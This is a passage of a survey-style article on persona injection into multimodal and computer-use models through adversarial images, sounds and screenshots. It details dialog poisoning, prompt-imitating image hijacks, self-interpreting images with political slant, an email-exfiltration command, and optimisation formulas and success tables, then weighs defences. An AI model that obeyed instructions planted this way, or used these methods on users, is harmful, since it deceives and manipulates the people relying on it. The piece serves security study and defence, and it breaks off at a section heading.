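# Persona injection through images, audio and screenshots in multimodal and computer-use agents

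## How images, sounds and screens can carry a persona into a model

Persona injection means making an AI model adopt a persona through content that a third party supplies, without the user's knowledge. A persona here is a consistent manner of responding, which may be a speaking style, a named character, or a trait such as flattery or malice. The content may be a photograph, a few seconds of sound or whatever is on a computer screen. Multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, audio or both as input, are at risk. Demonstrations range from a 2023 image that made a chatbot talk like a pirate to picture frames and sound clips, published in November 2026, that push open models toward an "evil" or a flattering character.

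Persona injection matters more now that some of these models operate computers. A computer-use agent reads screenshots and issues clicks and keystrokes, and much of what appears on its screen comes from strangers. Persona results come mostly from conversations with fairly small open-weight models, while attacks on agents have mostly aimed to get a single command carried out. Neither is direct evidence of how a planted persona affects an agent at work.

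### Assigned and injected personas

Developers give every chat model a persona. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) describe post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a product, as teaching the model to be a "helpful assistant". They also note that models drift from this persona after narrow further training, or during a conversation. A developer can change the persona with standing instructions, and a user can ask for a different one. These are assigned personas. A persona is injected if an outsider chose it without the user's knowledge, and it may sound exactly like an assigned one.

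Injection can also produce a persona that the model won't adopt when a user asks for it. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the open model MiniGPT-4 a question about a photograph of a lake. The model declined a user's request to answer in the voice of Harry Potter and gave a plain answer, but it answered in character when the researchers hid the equivalent instruction in the picture.

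That example also shows why it helps to separate styles from characters. A style, such as pirate talk, changes the wording but leaves the information mostly intact, while a character can also add content from its own world. The Harry Potter reply moved the lake to Hogwarts and offered a web link for visitors. Traits such as flattery and malice are harder to detect than styles or characters because they have no fixed vocabulary and show up as a tendency over many answers. Researchers therefore have to sample many replies and have a judge, usually another language model, score them, so the results depend partly on the judge. Bissenali and colleagues tested for an evil persona using 56 open-ended questions, with 20 replies to each, and they acknowledge that their judge scored misbehaviour in general rather than that specific persona.

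### From pixels and sound to vectors

A language model computes on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A program splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own vector, called an embedding. Images and sounds need an extra network, called an encoder, to convert them into vectors of the same length.

Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes how an open model used in many of the later experiments turns images into tokens. The software resizes the picture so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, then cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder computes a vector of visual features for each square. A small connecting network merges the vectors of every four neighbouring squares into one and converts the result to the length of a text embedding, which is 3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version. A picture of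 448 by 448 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares, and so 256 image tokens. A border 28 pixels wide takes up 60 of these tokens. Bissenali and colleagues used a border of this size for their frames on this model.

What happens next is the important part, and it is very simple. The image vectors go into the model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it in a summary of the same design. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the operation as a formula, here in words:

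reply = decoder( embedding of the text ‖ encoding of the image )

The double bar means that one sequence follows the other. The decoder is the language model itself. It produces the reply one token at a time, using everything earlier in the sequence, including the user's words and the picture. A picture can therefore influence the whole reply, including the parts that don't describe it.

Sound enters a model in a similar way. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes software that turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch carries from moment to moment. An audio encoder then produces one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound. The successor, described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), uses one vector for about every 160 milliseconds, but it still turns text, sound and pictures into "a unified sequence of representations".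 Some newer designs, such as the one in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), also feed visual information into several layers of the language model, not only at the start.

Attackers exploit the finer control that non-text inputs give them over the vectors a model receives. Text must be built from a fixed vocabulary, about 150,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni, whereas pixel values can change in much smaller steps and the resulting vectors need not match any word. Machine-learning engineers had already found that a soft prompt, a learned set of vectors that corresponds to no words, can steer a model as a written instruction does. An outsider cannot type a soft prompt into someone else's chatbot but can supply a picture, which the model's own encoder turns into vectors. Zhang and colleagues used this route for their attack.

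A hidden "instruction" of this kind is therefore usually not concealed writing. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tried to make an image whose encoding matched the embedding of a written command. This failed because the two encoders came from different models and had not been trained to produce matching encodings. They succeeded by searching for an image that produced the desired reply, regardless of its encoding.

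### When the user is the victim

Much of the research on adversarial images concerns jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and submits a doctored picture to get something the developer has forbidden. Persona injection is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an innocent user, the victim, then gives to the model.

The distinction changes what counts as success. An injector, unlike a jailbreaker, needs the reply to relate to the picture, because a user who asks about a price chart and gets a rant will notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore required each reply to serve the attacker's aim and still answer the question sensibly. In their comparison, images from an earlier jailbreaking method never met the second requirement, as none of the replies was relevant to the question and the picture.

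The same technique can be used to jailbreak a model or to give it a persona, which makes the literature confusing. Bissenali and colleagues trained some frames to make models comply with harmful requests and others to induce personas. Only the first kind competes with earlier jailbreaks on the standard benchmarks, so a high score on those benchmarks is not evidence about personas.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that even a chatbot with no internet connection is exposed, because the user can give it an image or recording that contains the injection. Their examples include a picture in a marketing email, the photo on a job applicant's CV and a voice message.

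### Signals people cannot read, and words they can

Attackers have used two kinds of carrier. One is a pattern in the pixels or sound that is computed to affect the model and means nothing to a person. The other is ordinary content that both people and the model can read, such as a sentence on a web page or a sign in a photograph.

Instructions that reached a language model as text already worked in 2023. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe models that summarise web pages as vulnerable to commands planted in those pages. But when they added a written instruction to an image or a spoken one to a sound clip, their two test models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, did not follow it. Zhang and colleagues got the same result with three open models, which could not reliably recognise even black text on a white background. These failures reflected the models' limited abilities rather than any defence, and they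 could not last. Agents must read button labels to be useful, and Qwen Team advertised the ability to parse documents, handwriting and tables as a main feature of Qwen2.5-VL.

The two carriers need different defenses. Slight blurring or compression may destroy a computed signal while leaving a printed sentence legible. A filter that looks for suspicious wording cannot detect a pattern of pixels. Text in almost the same shade as its background is a borderline case. People overlook it, but it belongs with the readable carrier because it works only if the model can read it.

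### How large a change is

The usual computed signal is an adversarial perturbation, a change to pixels or sound that is calculated to alter a model's output and that people may not notice. Researchers generally limit the size of the change in advance. A common limit for images is 32/255. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets each value rise or fall by at most 32, or about 12.5% of the range. Every value can change by the full amount, so the total change to a picture can be considerable.

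Bissenali and colleagues applied this limit only to the border of their frames. They shrank the user's photo to fit inside and measured changes to the border from an initial frame design, not from the photo. For sound, they let each sample change by up to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 5% of the range. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit, and some of their changes look like processing faults.

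A tighter limit on changes to the image makes the attack subtler but weaker. When Zhang and colleagues trained images to make MiniGPT-4 answer in a positive tone, 44% of replies complied with a limit of 32/255 and 26% with a limit of 16/255. The limit controls only the size of the change, so a person may still notice it, and the model may no longer describe the picture correctly.

### Who can build such an input

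To compute a perturbation efficiently, an attacker works out how a tiny change to each pixel would shift the model's output, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. That calculation normally requires the model's weights. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard terms for an attacker's level of access. White-box access includes the weights, black-box access means only sending inputs and observing outputs, and grey-box access adds partial knowledge, such as the developer's standing instructions.

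An attacker needs white-box access only while building the attack. The finished frame or clip is an ordinary file, and anyone can spread it without access to the victim's system. But the file is tailored to the model used to build it. Bissenali and colleagues state that their method does not apply to closed models, which companies serve over the internet without releasing the weights.

An attacker could get around this if the attack transfers, meaning that images built on one model also work on another. Zhang and colleagues built images on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on other models. On LLaVA, the share of positive replies rose from 13% to 47%. On OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, it fell from 28% to 23%, so the images did not have the intended effect. Even the successful results somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because the researchers tried ten versions of each image and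 kept the one that did best. An attacker could do the same only by testing the images on the target model first.

Anyone who can post a comment can write readable text, and that text does not depend on a particular model's weights. This is one reason research on closed commercial agents relies so heavily on readable text.

### The screenshot loop

A computer-use agent collects images continually, rather than waiting for its user to supply them as an ordinary chatbot does. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation for its Claude models, the example task is to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. Claude has no direct connection to the machine, so it requests a screenshot, which a separate program takes and sends back as an image. Claude then requests an action, such as a left click at given coordinates, the program performs it, and another screenshot follows. The cycle repeats without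 the user's involvement until Claude stops requesting actions. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes essentially the same loop, with a new screenshot after each batch of actions.

Each screenshot enters the model much as a photograph does. Anthropic counts one visual token for every patch of 28 by 28 pixels, after shrinking large images, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 1,024 patches. By Anthropic's rule, a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels comes to 1,716 tokens if no shrinking is needed, and an advertisement of 300 by 250 pixels would supply about a hundred of those. In Anthropic's sample code, each screenshot also joins the conversation, so an image that appeared on screen early on is still in the context several clicks later. Content can also enter through the structure of a web page, which a browser tool described in Anthropic's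 *Build production agents with computer use* reads alongside the picture of the page.

Both companies warn developers about this exposure. Anthropic says that instructions on web pages or in images might override the user's, and it runs automatic checks on screenshots. OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted and to count only the user's direct instructions as permission. This rule is sensible, but separating commands from data on a screen is hard. The rule also applies only to actions. Adopting a persona isn't an action that needs permission, so an agent that picked one up from an advertisement might never reach a step where the rule required it to stop and ask.

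## The 2023 image that made a chatbot talk like a pirate

Planting a persona through a picture goes back to July 2023, when Eugene Bagdasaryan, Tsung-Yin Hsieh, Ben Nassi and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech made a chatbot talk like a pirate. Text on a web page could already redirect a chatbot that read it, and the group wanted to know whether an image or a recording could do the same without the user seeing or hearing an instruction.

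The group used two open research models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. LLaVA accepted images, while PandaGPT also accepted sound and several other kinds of input. Each model joined an existing encoder to Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had made by further training Meta's LLaMA. The group used the 7-billion-parameter versions and called them relatively simple.

### Two approaches that failed

Neither model followed an instruction written visibly on a picture or spoken over a recording. Bagdasaryan and colleagues thought such instructions might work on models trained to read text in images or recognise spoken commands.

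Matching an image's encoding to that of a written instruction also failed, partly because the two encoders were mismatched. PandaGPT's encoder also turned a whole picture or clip into one vector, the same length as the vector for a single token of text, so a sentence would hardly fit. Even a perfect match would have served the attacker poorly, because the vectors would have carried the instruction but nothing about the picture, and the model could not have answered the user's questions about it. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the failure in informal experiments.

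### Dialog poisoning

The researchers succeeded by calculating a change to the picture that made the model answer a request for a description with one particular sentence. In the simplest use of this method, the sentence itself does the harm, and the attacker's influence ends with that reply. For example, one altered recording led PandaGPT to tell the user that it contained the song of a very rare bird and direct them to a website.

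Dialog poisoning makes the influence last, because the sentence the model produces is itself an instruction. It exploits the way chatbots keep track of a conversation. The language model does not remember earlier turns, so the software around it supplies the previous exchange again with every new question. Once the altered picture has produced the planted reply, the model computes its next answer from this sequence:

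second reply = decoder( first question ‖ altered image ‖ planted instruction ‖ second question )

By then the instruction is ordinary text that the model itself wrote earlier in the conversation. A model that has just said it will talk like a pirate tends to do so. How well this works depends on how well the model follows instructions and keeps to the context, so a more capable model could be easier to steer this way.

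The researchers found two ways to place the instruction in the model's first reply. In the first, the model output the marker that opens the user's turn, so the instruction seemed to come from the user. A chatbot's software may filter out such markers, so the researchers chose the second way, in which the model output the instruction phrased as its own resolution.

The software adds later questions to the end of the history, so the planted reply stays in place and can influence every answer for as long as the software keeps including it. Nassi (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds*, described the attack as working through the last *k* replies, where *k* is the number the chatbot takes into account. The instruction is gone once the planted reply falls outside that window or the user starts a new conversation without the picture.

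The altered image also stays in the conversation history and might affect later answers directly. The researchers attributed the lasting effect to the planted sentence, which is plausible, but they did not report results for the same sentence after an unaltered image. Only that comparison would have separated the sentence's effect from the image's.

### What the models did

Only two of the published examples involve a persona, and both used images given to LLaVA. One image made the model talk like a pirate, and another, a picture of a building, made it answer as Harry Potter. Other examples carried instructions to keep mentioning a cow or, in a sound clip for PandaGPT, to keep bringing up Italy, and a model can do either in its normal voice. The 2023 work therefore showed that a sound could plant a lasting instruction, but not that it could plant a persona. In a more dangerous example, an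 altered copy of a well-known picture of a crying boy carried an instruction to tell the user how to burn down a house.

The researchers released sample dialogues with their code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The attack worked inconsistently in them. In one, LLaVA's planted reply was a promise to mention a cow every time. When the user asked for the capital of the United States, the model answered just "Cow". It then recommended a visit to the national zoo and described a bird, a walkway and some water in the picture, but neither answer mentioned a cow. In a second dialogue, the researchers had altered only a few rows of pixels in the same photo. LLaVA named Cow as the capital and praised the city's food and history, but again left the cow out when it described the picture.

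Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that the altered inputs kept their content, so a model could still answer questions about them correctly. The dialogues only partly support this. Both descriptions of the photo include water and something to walk on, but one has a bird and the other a bench. The planted first reply gives no description, although the user had asked for one. An instruction that should have affected only the wording also led to a false answer about a capital city.

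The Harry Potter dialogue has a similar problem. LLaVA identified the school in the picture as Hogwarts and listed Potions, Herbology and Charms among its classes, which suits the character but gives the user no information about the building. When the user asked it to compare Harry's school with the one in the picture, LLaVA replied that both were Hogwarts and that the user could see the differences.

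According to a 2023 trade-press article, Dark Reading's *LLMs Open to Manipulation Using Doctored Images, Audio*, a poisoned chatbot keeps speaking in the instructed style for the whole conversation, even after the user stops asking about the picture. The attack should work this way in principle, but in the cow dialogues LLaVA lapsed within three questions.

### How far the evidence went

The researchers presented their examples as proofs of concept, made with little computing power. They published individual conversations but did not report how often an image worked. They also warned that rerunning an example might give a different result, because the models' replies are partly random. The user in their image dialogues always starts by asking for a description, but a real user might well start with something else.

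The attack also required white-box access. Bagdasaryan and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that state-of-the-art models were openly available and that closed ones might leak. Nassi told the Black Hat Europe security conference in December 2023 that an attacker still had to compute a separate change for each model. Nassi added that people might notice the change, because the group had not limited its size, and that compressing the file might spoil it.

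For a real attacker, the biggest weakness was probably that the user could read the instruction in the model's first reply. Bagdasaryan told Dark Reading that the user "has no idea" the image or audio contains something bad, but that is true only until the reply appears. The group suggested paraphrasing the instruction to make it less obvious, provided the model could still follow it. Zhang and colleagues later removed the need for the model to state the instruction by hiding one that shapes its answers directly.

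### Imitating a written prompt

*Image Hijacks*, from September 2023, had already offered a way to manage without the announcement, although its test case was a false belief and not a persona. Bailey and colleagues wanted an image that would make a model behave as if someone had typed a certain prompt. They first ran the model with that prompt and an ordinary picture on a large collection of everyday requests, and recorded the output. Then they took the prompt away and adjusted the picture until the output came as close as possible to the recording. In symbols, they looked for an image x* such that

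M( x*, question ) ≈ M( ordinary image, prompt + question )

for all the questions, where M is the model's output. The encoding of x* need not resemble the encoding of the prompt, so the method avoids the problem that had defeated the earlier attempt.

They trained the image to match the model's probabilities for each next token. The text of the answers would have provided very little information about the prompt, since a prompt about one subject leaves most answers unchanged. The probabilities provide more because they can shift slightly even when the wording stays the same.

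In the test, Bailey and colleagues used the prompt to tell a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA that the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome. They then asked it 20 questions whose answers depend on the tower's location and checked the replies by hand. Each limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any colour value.

| What the model received | Replies consistent with Rome |
|---|---|
| Written prompt with an ordinary picture | 100% |
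| Altered picture, no limit on the change | 85% |
| Altered picture, limit of 64/255 | 70% |
| Altered picture, limit of 32/255 | 40% |
| Altered picture, limit of 16/255 | 10% |
| Altered picture, limit of 8/255 | 5% |
| Unaltered picture, no prompt | 0% |

The stronger images did more than make the model repeat the prompt. When asked about the river beside the tower, for instance, it named the Tiber. But a 5% rate is one reply in 20. The abstract reports success rates above 80% for every type of attack and describes the changes to the images as small, but for this attack no image had both a small change and a success rate above 80%.

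Forcing a fixed sentence was far easier. With a limit of 8/255, an image made the same model reply with one exact sentence to 99% of requests that weren't used to train the image. That sentence invited the user to download a file, so this was not a test of dialog poisoning. Still, the gap between 99% and 5% suggests why dialog poisoning was a practical choice in 2023. The image has to produce only one sentence, which then influences later answers through the model's ordinary handling of text, whereas an image that imitates a prompt has to influence every answer itself.

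Bailey and colleagues did not test a persona, so their results don't show whether a pirate prompt is easier to imitate than a false fact. It might be, because a pirate prompt changes the wording of nearly every answer and so gives the training more signal.

They did have agents in mind, and one of their images made LLaVA copy the user's request into a command for sending an email to the attacker. With pixel changes limited to 32/255, the command was usable in 96% of trials. The assistant that would carry it out was hypothetical, so the test measured only the text the model produced. To imitate an attacker who controls one picture on a web page while an assistant reads screenshots of the whole display, they confined the change to a square patch and went back to forcing a fixed sentence. In a fixed position, a patch covering 7% of the image succeeded 95% of the time. When the patch could appear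 anywhere, it had to cover 51% of the image to reach 98%. These movable patches developed recognisable lettering and objects, and they still worked after heavy compression, which Nassi had listed as a possible weakness of the Cornell images.

Fixed-sentence images built for LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, a model of a different design, and images built for BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues then built one image for both LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP. It worked on LLaVA in 99.8% of trials, on InstructBLIP in 80.6%, and on BLIP-2 in none. BLIP-2 did become somewhat more likely to produce the target sentence as the image was trained, which they took as a sign that training an image on more models at once might eventually make it work on unfamiliar ones.

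## Self-interpreting images: a hidden instruction about how to answer

An image that imitates a written prompt, as in the work of Bailey and colleagues, can at best do as well as the prompt. Zhang and colleagues removed that limit by training each image on answers written by a more capable model. Some of the images made a chatbot do things it would not do when asked in words. The team first posted the work in July 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Its members came from Cornell Tech and the University of Massachusetts Amherst and included two of the people behind the pirate image.

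A self-interpreting image carries a meta-instruction, a hidden instruction about how to answer, and the model still answers the user's question. In one example, the user shows LLaVA a chart of a share price and asks how the steep fall at the end might affect investors' confidence. LLaVA answers that confidence could suffer when it sees the ordinary chart, but describes the fall as a chance to buy at a lower price when the chart has been altered to produce a positive tone.

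### Two conditions for every answer

Each reply must have the quality the attacker chose and also answer the user's question about the picture. Either condition is easy to meet alone. In the researchers' example, the picture is a diagram from their own paper. If the image forces one fixed sentence, LLaVA calls the paper excellent even when the user has asked what a term in it means. If the image carries a meta-instruction instead, LLaVA explains the term and then adds that the idea is brilliant.

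The quality the attacker chose may show only when a question is open to interpretation. In another example, a user asks LLaVA about a picture of an apple. The model says that the apple is red whether the picture is untouched or carries a hidden Democratic or Republican slant, so a simple factual question would not reveal the slant. The user then asks what the colour represents. With the untouched picture, the model says red means that the apple is ripe. With the Democratic version, it says red stands for the redistribution of wealth, and with the Republican version, for the blood of Americans who died for freedom.

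### From question-and-answer pairs to a soft prompt

For each picture, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 questions that a user might ask, and then answer them in the desired manner. They used 40 of the pairs to train the image and kept 60 for testing. Training meant looking for a change to the picture that brought the model's output as close as possible to the written answers:

minimise over δ: Σᵢ L( M( pᵢ, x + δ ), yᵢ ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

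Here x is the original picture and δ is the change to its pixels, so x + δ is the picture the user receives. M is the model, whose weights stay fixed. The i-th training question is pᵢ, and yᵢ is the answer ChatGPT wrote for it. L is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the words of yᵢ, and Σᵢ adds it up over the training questions. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed, which was 32/255 for any colour value in the main tests.

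Both conditions come from the answers rather than the formula, because each yᵢ addresses its own question about the picture and nearly all of them have the attacker's quality. No fixed sentence could match 40 different answers. The answers share a manner, so the best change to the image pushes the model toward that manner while the question and the scene still determine the content. The finished image therefore acts as a soft prompt, except that its vectors must also convey what is in the picture.

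Images trained on a single question tend to fail on others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Attention Hijacking*, using images that force one fixed reply, an apology for being unable to help. On the open model InternVL-2.5, images made with a standard method worked in 93% of trials with the question used in training, 34% with similar questions and 3.5% with questions unrelated to the picture. They raised the success rate on unrelated questions to 96% by making the model attend more to the image and less to the text as it replied. This approach would probably not suit a meta-instruction, since the model has to attend to the user's question to answer it.

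With Zhang and colleagues' method, an attacker has to repeat the calculation for every picture, which takes between one and three and a half hours each time on the researchers' hardware. The test questions also came from the same ChatGPT procedure as the training questions, so the results apply to new questions about a known picture, written by ChatGPT to resemble users' questions.

### Twelve goals on three models

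The researchers tested MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, three open models from 2023, each built on a language model with 13 billion parameters. They used 15 photographs from standard research collections and twelve goals:

- a positive, negative or neutral tone
- formal or informal language
- English, French or Spanish
- a Republican or Democratic slant
- a promotion for an investment scheme, or a particular web address

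The first ten are ways of responding, so they count as personas, though rather thin ones. The promotion and the web address only add outside content to an answer.

Small classifiers scored tone, formality and language, while ChatGPT judged political slant and promotion. For comparison, the researchers asked the models the same questions with the unaltered image, once with no instruction and once with a written instruction added to the question. The written version shows how well the model follows such an instruction when it is stated openly. It is not a competing attack, because an attacker cannot add text to the user's question.

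Each cell lists the share of replies that had the desired quality with no instruction, with a written instruction and with the altered image, in that order.

| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44% | 13 / 68 / 41% | 11 / 36 / 43% |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33% | 3 / 25 / 5% | 26 / 2 / 18% |
| Informal language | 1 / 60 / 18% | 2 / 2 / 36% | 7 / 99 / 21% |
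| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80% | 0 / 1 / 21% | 0 / 1 / 37% |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79% | 0 / 8 / 31% | 0 / 5 / 36% |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45% | 0 / 27 / 18% | 0 / 13 / 27% |
| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38% | 0 / 37 / 15% | 0 / 10 / 37% |
| Promotion | 0 / 36 / 51% | 0 / 9 / 33% | 0 / 1 / 49% |
| Web address | 0 / 11 / 22% | 0 / 9 / 25% | 0 / 1 / 31% |

The table leaves out neutral tone, formal language and English because the models answered in those ways 63% to 100% of the time without any instruction.

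The images did better than the written instruction in 20 of these 27 comparisons, but the written instructions often failed, so an image could do better and still have a low success rate. LLaVA, for example, answered in Spanish 1% of the time when asked to and 21% of the time with the altered image. Only three of the 27 image results are above 50%, all of them on MiniGPT-4.

In several cases, the images worked much less well than written instructions, so Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all twelve meta-instructions do about as well as written ones. On MiniGPT-4, the images raised the share of positive replies from 18% to 44%, but a written instruction raised it to 61%. For informal language, the images reached 18% and a written instruction 60%. On LLaVA, the images raised the share of negative replies only from 3% to 5%, while a written instruction raised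 it to 25%. On InstructBLIP, images meant to produce a negative tone made negative replies rarer.

InstructBLIP's results with written instructions are also strange. A written request for negative answers cut their share from 26% to 2%, and a request for formal answers cut the share of formal answers from 94% to 13%. Either the model misunderstood such requests or the classifiers misjudged its replies, so doing better than a written instruction on this model doesn't mean much.

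### Whether the answers still fit the picture

ChatGPT judged about 96% of the replies to be relevant to both the question and the picture. The researchers report this separately from the success rates above, but the share of replies that are both successful and relevant can be at most about 4 percentage points lower than the success rate. If 44% of replies are positive, for example, at least about 40% must be both positive and relevant.

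A reply can be relevant to an image and still be false, though. Given an unaltered photograph of armed men, LLaVA answered that it could not tell what they were fighting for. It identified them as terrorists, probably Taliban, preparing an attack when given one altered version, and as a liberation army fighting for freedom when given another. Both of these replies answer a question about the men, but they can't both be right, and either would suit an attacker who wants to spread propaganda.

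The changes also degraded the model's representation of the picture. The researchers compared the vectors that MiniGPT-4's encoder produced for the original pictures with those for other images, scoring them on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Altered pictures averaged 0.58, compared with 0.69 for copies with harmless edits such as compression, blurring or flipping, and 0.54 for unrelated photographs. The altered pictures' score was thus closer to that of unrelated photographs than to that of the harmless copies. The same was true for InstructBLIP, but not quite for LLaVA.

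The alterations did less obvious damage to the models' ability to recognise what was in a picture. When the researchers asked whether the correct label described the picture, LLaVA answered yes for 100% of untouched pictures and 96% of altered ones. InstructBLIP dropped from 93% to 83%. MiniGPT-4 hardly changed, from 69% to 67%, but it already rejected almost a third of the correct labels for untouched pictures, so its result is not a very sensitive test.

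### Character voices

None of these figures covers a named character. Zhang and colleagues only illustrated character voices, using one photograph of a lake and one question about the best season to visit it. Their introduction attributes the Harry Potter result to LLaVA, but the example's caption attributes it to MiniGPT-4.

Besides Harry Potter, the examples include a pirate and Ernest Hemingway. The pirate recommended mid-May to early September, which roughly agrees with the model's plain answer of summer. The Hemingway voice placed the peak season when the trees turn gold and the sky turns grey, so the literary style changed the answer to autumn. With only one answer for each voice, we can't tell how often the images produced the voice or how often the voice changed a fact.

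The Harry Potter example matters mainly because MiniGPT-4 declined the written request on the grounds that it could not imitate particular people, although it evidently could. The researchers conjecture that instruction-tuning, the further training that taught these models to describe pictures, suppressed some abilities of the underlying language models, and that an image acting as a soft prompt can recover them. The Spanish results fit this idea, because LLaVA almost never wrote Spanish on request but an image could make it do so.

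The researchers didn't test the conjecture, for example by giving the same written requests to the underlying language model on its own. The images may have worked better simply because the researchers fitted each one to 40 sample answers, while the written instruction was usually a single line in one fixed wording. A better-worded request, or one with a few sample answers, might have worked as well as the images.

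On either explanation, a model's refusal to play a malicious character when asked in text is weak evidence that no image could bring the character out. For these three models, at least, a developer could not safely draw that conclusion from a refusal.

### Subtler changes and other models

The researchers also tried limiting the total change to the image instead of the change to each colour value. They measured total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values, so an attacker could alter some places heavily and others hardly at all. On MiniGPT-4, 25% of replies were positive under the tightest limit, 40% under a looser one and 83% under the loosest, compared with 61% for a written instruction. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that people notice changes under the tightest limit less than a change of 16/255 per colour value, but they did not show their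 own images to human viewers.

Images built on one version of MiniGPT-4 also transferred fairly well to open models other than LLaVA. Positive replies rose from 15% to 32% on a smaller MiniGPT-4, from 26% to 44% on a version with a different language model, and from 11% to 31% on InstructBLIP. Negative replies also rose on these three models, but on LLaVA they rose only from 3% to 12%.

Images borrowed from another model often worked better than images made for the target. On InstructBLIP, 42% of replies were negative with images made for MiniGPT-4, compared with 18% with images made for InstructBLIP itself. This is probably because the researchers kept the best of ten versions of each borrowed image, so the figures in the main table may understate what a more patient attacker could achieve.

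On OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, the images failed for both positive and negative tone, with negative replies rising only from 5% to 6%. Neutral replies rose from 67% to 83%, but neutral is the model's usual tone, so this may only mean that altered pictures make its answers blander. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may process images in some unknown way before reading them, or may use a different kind of encoder. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, later reported success against several closed models, but their method also lays limited-strength text over the picture, so it isn't a pure pixel signal like the one that failed here.

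### Compression and visible patches

JPEG compression, which websites and messaging apps often apply, removed most of the effect. On MiniGPT-4, positive replies fell from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for untouched pictures. DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean up a picture, also reduced them to 23%.

The researchers list adding random noise as one of three defences that block the attack, but in their own results it was worse than no defence. With noise, positive replies rose to 66% and negative replies stayed at 32%.

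An attacker can also prepare for compression. The researchers borrowed the moving patch of Bailey and colleagues, which confines the change to a visible area of the picture. With the patch, 54% of replies were positive without a defence and 52% after compression, though DiffPure still reduced this to 25%. For negative tone, the patch recovered only part of the effect, and 26% of replies were negative after compression. People can also see the patch, which defeats much of the purpose of a hidden instruction. The researchers left open whether an attacker could make a hidden change that survives compression.

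The researchers also tested a way to detect these images. Flipping an ordinary picture or slightly changing its colour should barely change how the encoder represents it, but such edits may destroy a finely calculated signal. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity between a picture and its edited copies was 0.86 for untouched pictures and 0.61 for pictures with a hidden instruction. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40 and the ranges overlapped, so a detector would have confused many pictures with hidden instructions with normal ones.

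### Later work

The researchers released their code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* that rerunning the main comparison takes about 200 hours of computing, which is within reach of a university group. The follow-ups have mostly tried related attacks on newer models rather than repeating the study, so the figures above still come only from one team's runs.

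*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) sets a stricter requirement than a sensible answer. The model's replies must stay normal until the user raises a chosen topic, such as which shares to buy, and only then include the attacker's recommendation. Schlarmann and Hein trained each image to produce both a normal first reply and the planted one, and varied the length of the conversation in between. They counted a trial as a success only if no earlier reply contained any trace of the recommendation. The attack still worked after more than 25 unrelated turns on recent open models, including Qwen3-VL, with pixel changes of at most 8/255, a quarter of the size that Zhang and colleagues mainly used. It doesn't replicate Zhang and colleagues' result, because it plants a fixed recommendation rather than a manner of speaking, but it shows that newer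 open models still have the weakness.

Deleting the image partway through a conversation may not be enough, either. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) describes soft prompts on the text model Qwen3-8B that still produced the attacker's message after the researchers blocked the model from attending to them. A model stores intermediate results for every token it processes, and an earlier token can influence the results stored for later ones.

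*VisInject* (2026) is a reason for caution about all such success rates. It counts disrupted answers separately from answers that contain the attacker's chosen content, and reports only 19 confirmed or partial injections in 6,615 test pairs, about 0.3%. Every confirmed case used a screenshot of a kind that suited the planted content. In one, a small Qwen model mistook a screenshot of a code editor for a web browser and then gave the attacker's web address. Zhang and colleagues got a web address into 22% to 31% of replies, but they trained each image on answers about that picture, while *VisInject* tested universal attacks, which are meant to work across many inputs.

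There is also no direct comparison between meta-instructions and the newest persona attacks. Bissenali and colleagues compared their picture frames with four earlier jailbreaking methods, but not with meta-instructions.

Zhang and colleagues studied chatbots that only answer questions and left agents to future work. An agent's user may see the finished task and never read the model's description of a picture, so they would be less likely to notice an attack from its odd tone. But the attacker would also need the tone to affect the agent's decisions. Zhang and colleagues made LLaVA write cheerfully about a falling share price, but they did not test whether this would change a decision to buy or sell.

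## Picture frames that induce a character trait: VISOR and SteeringFrames

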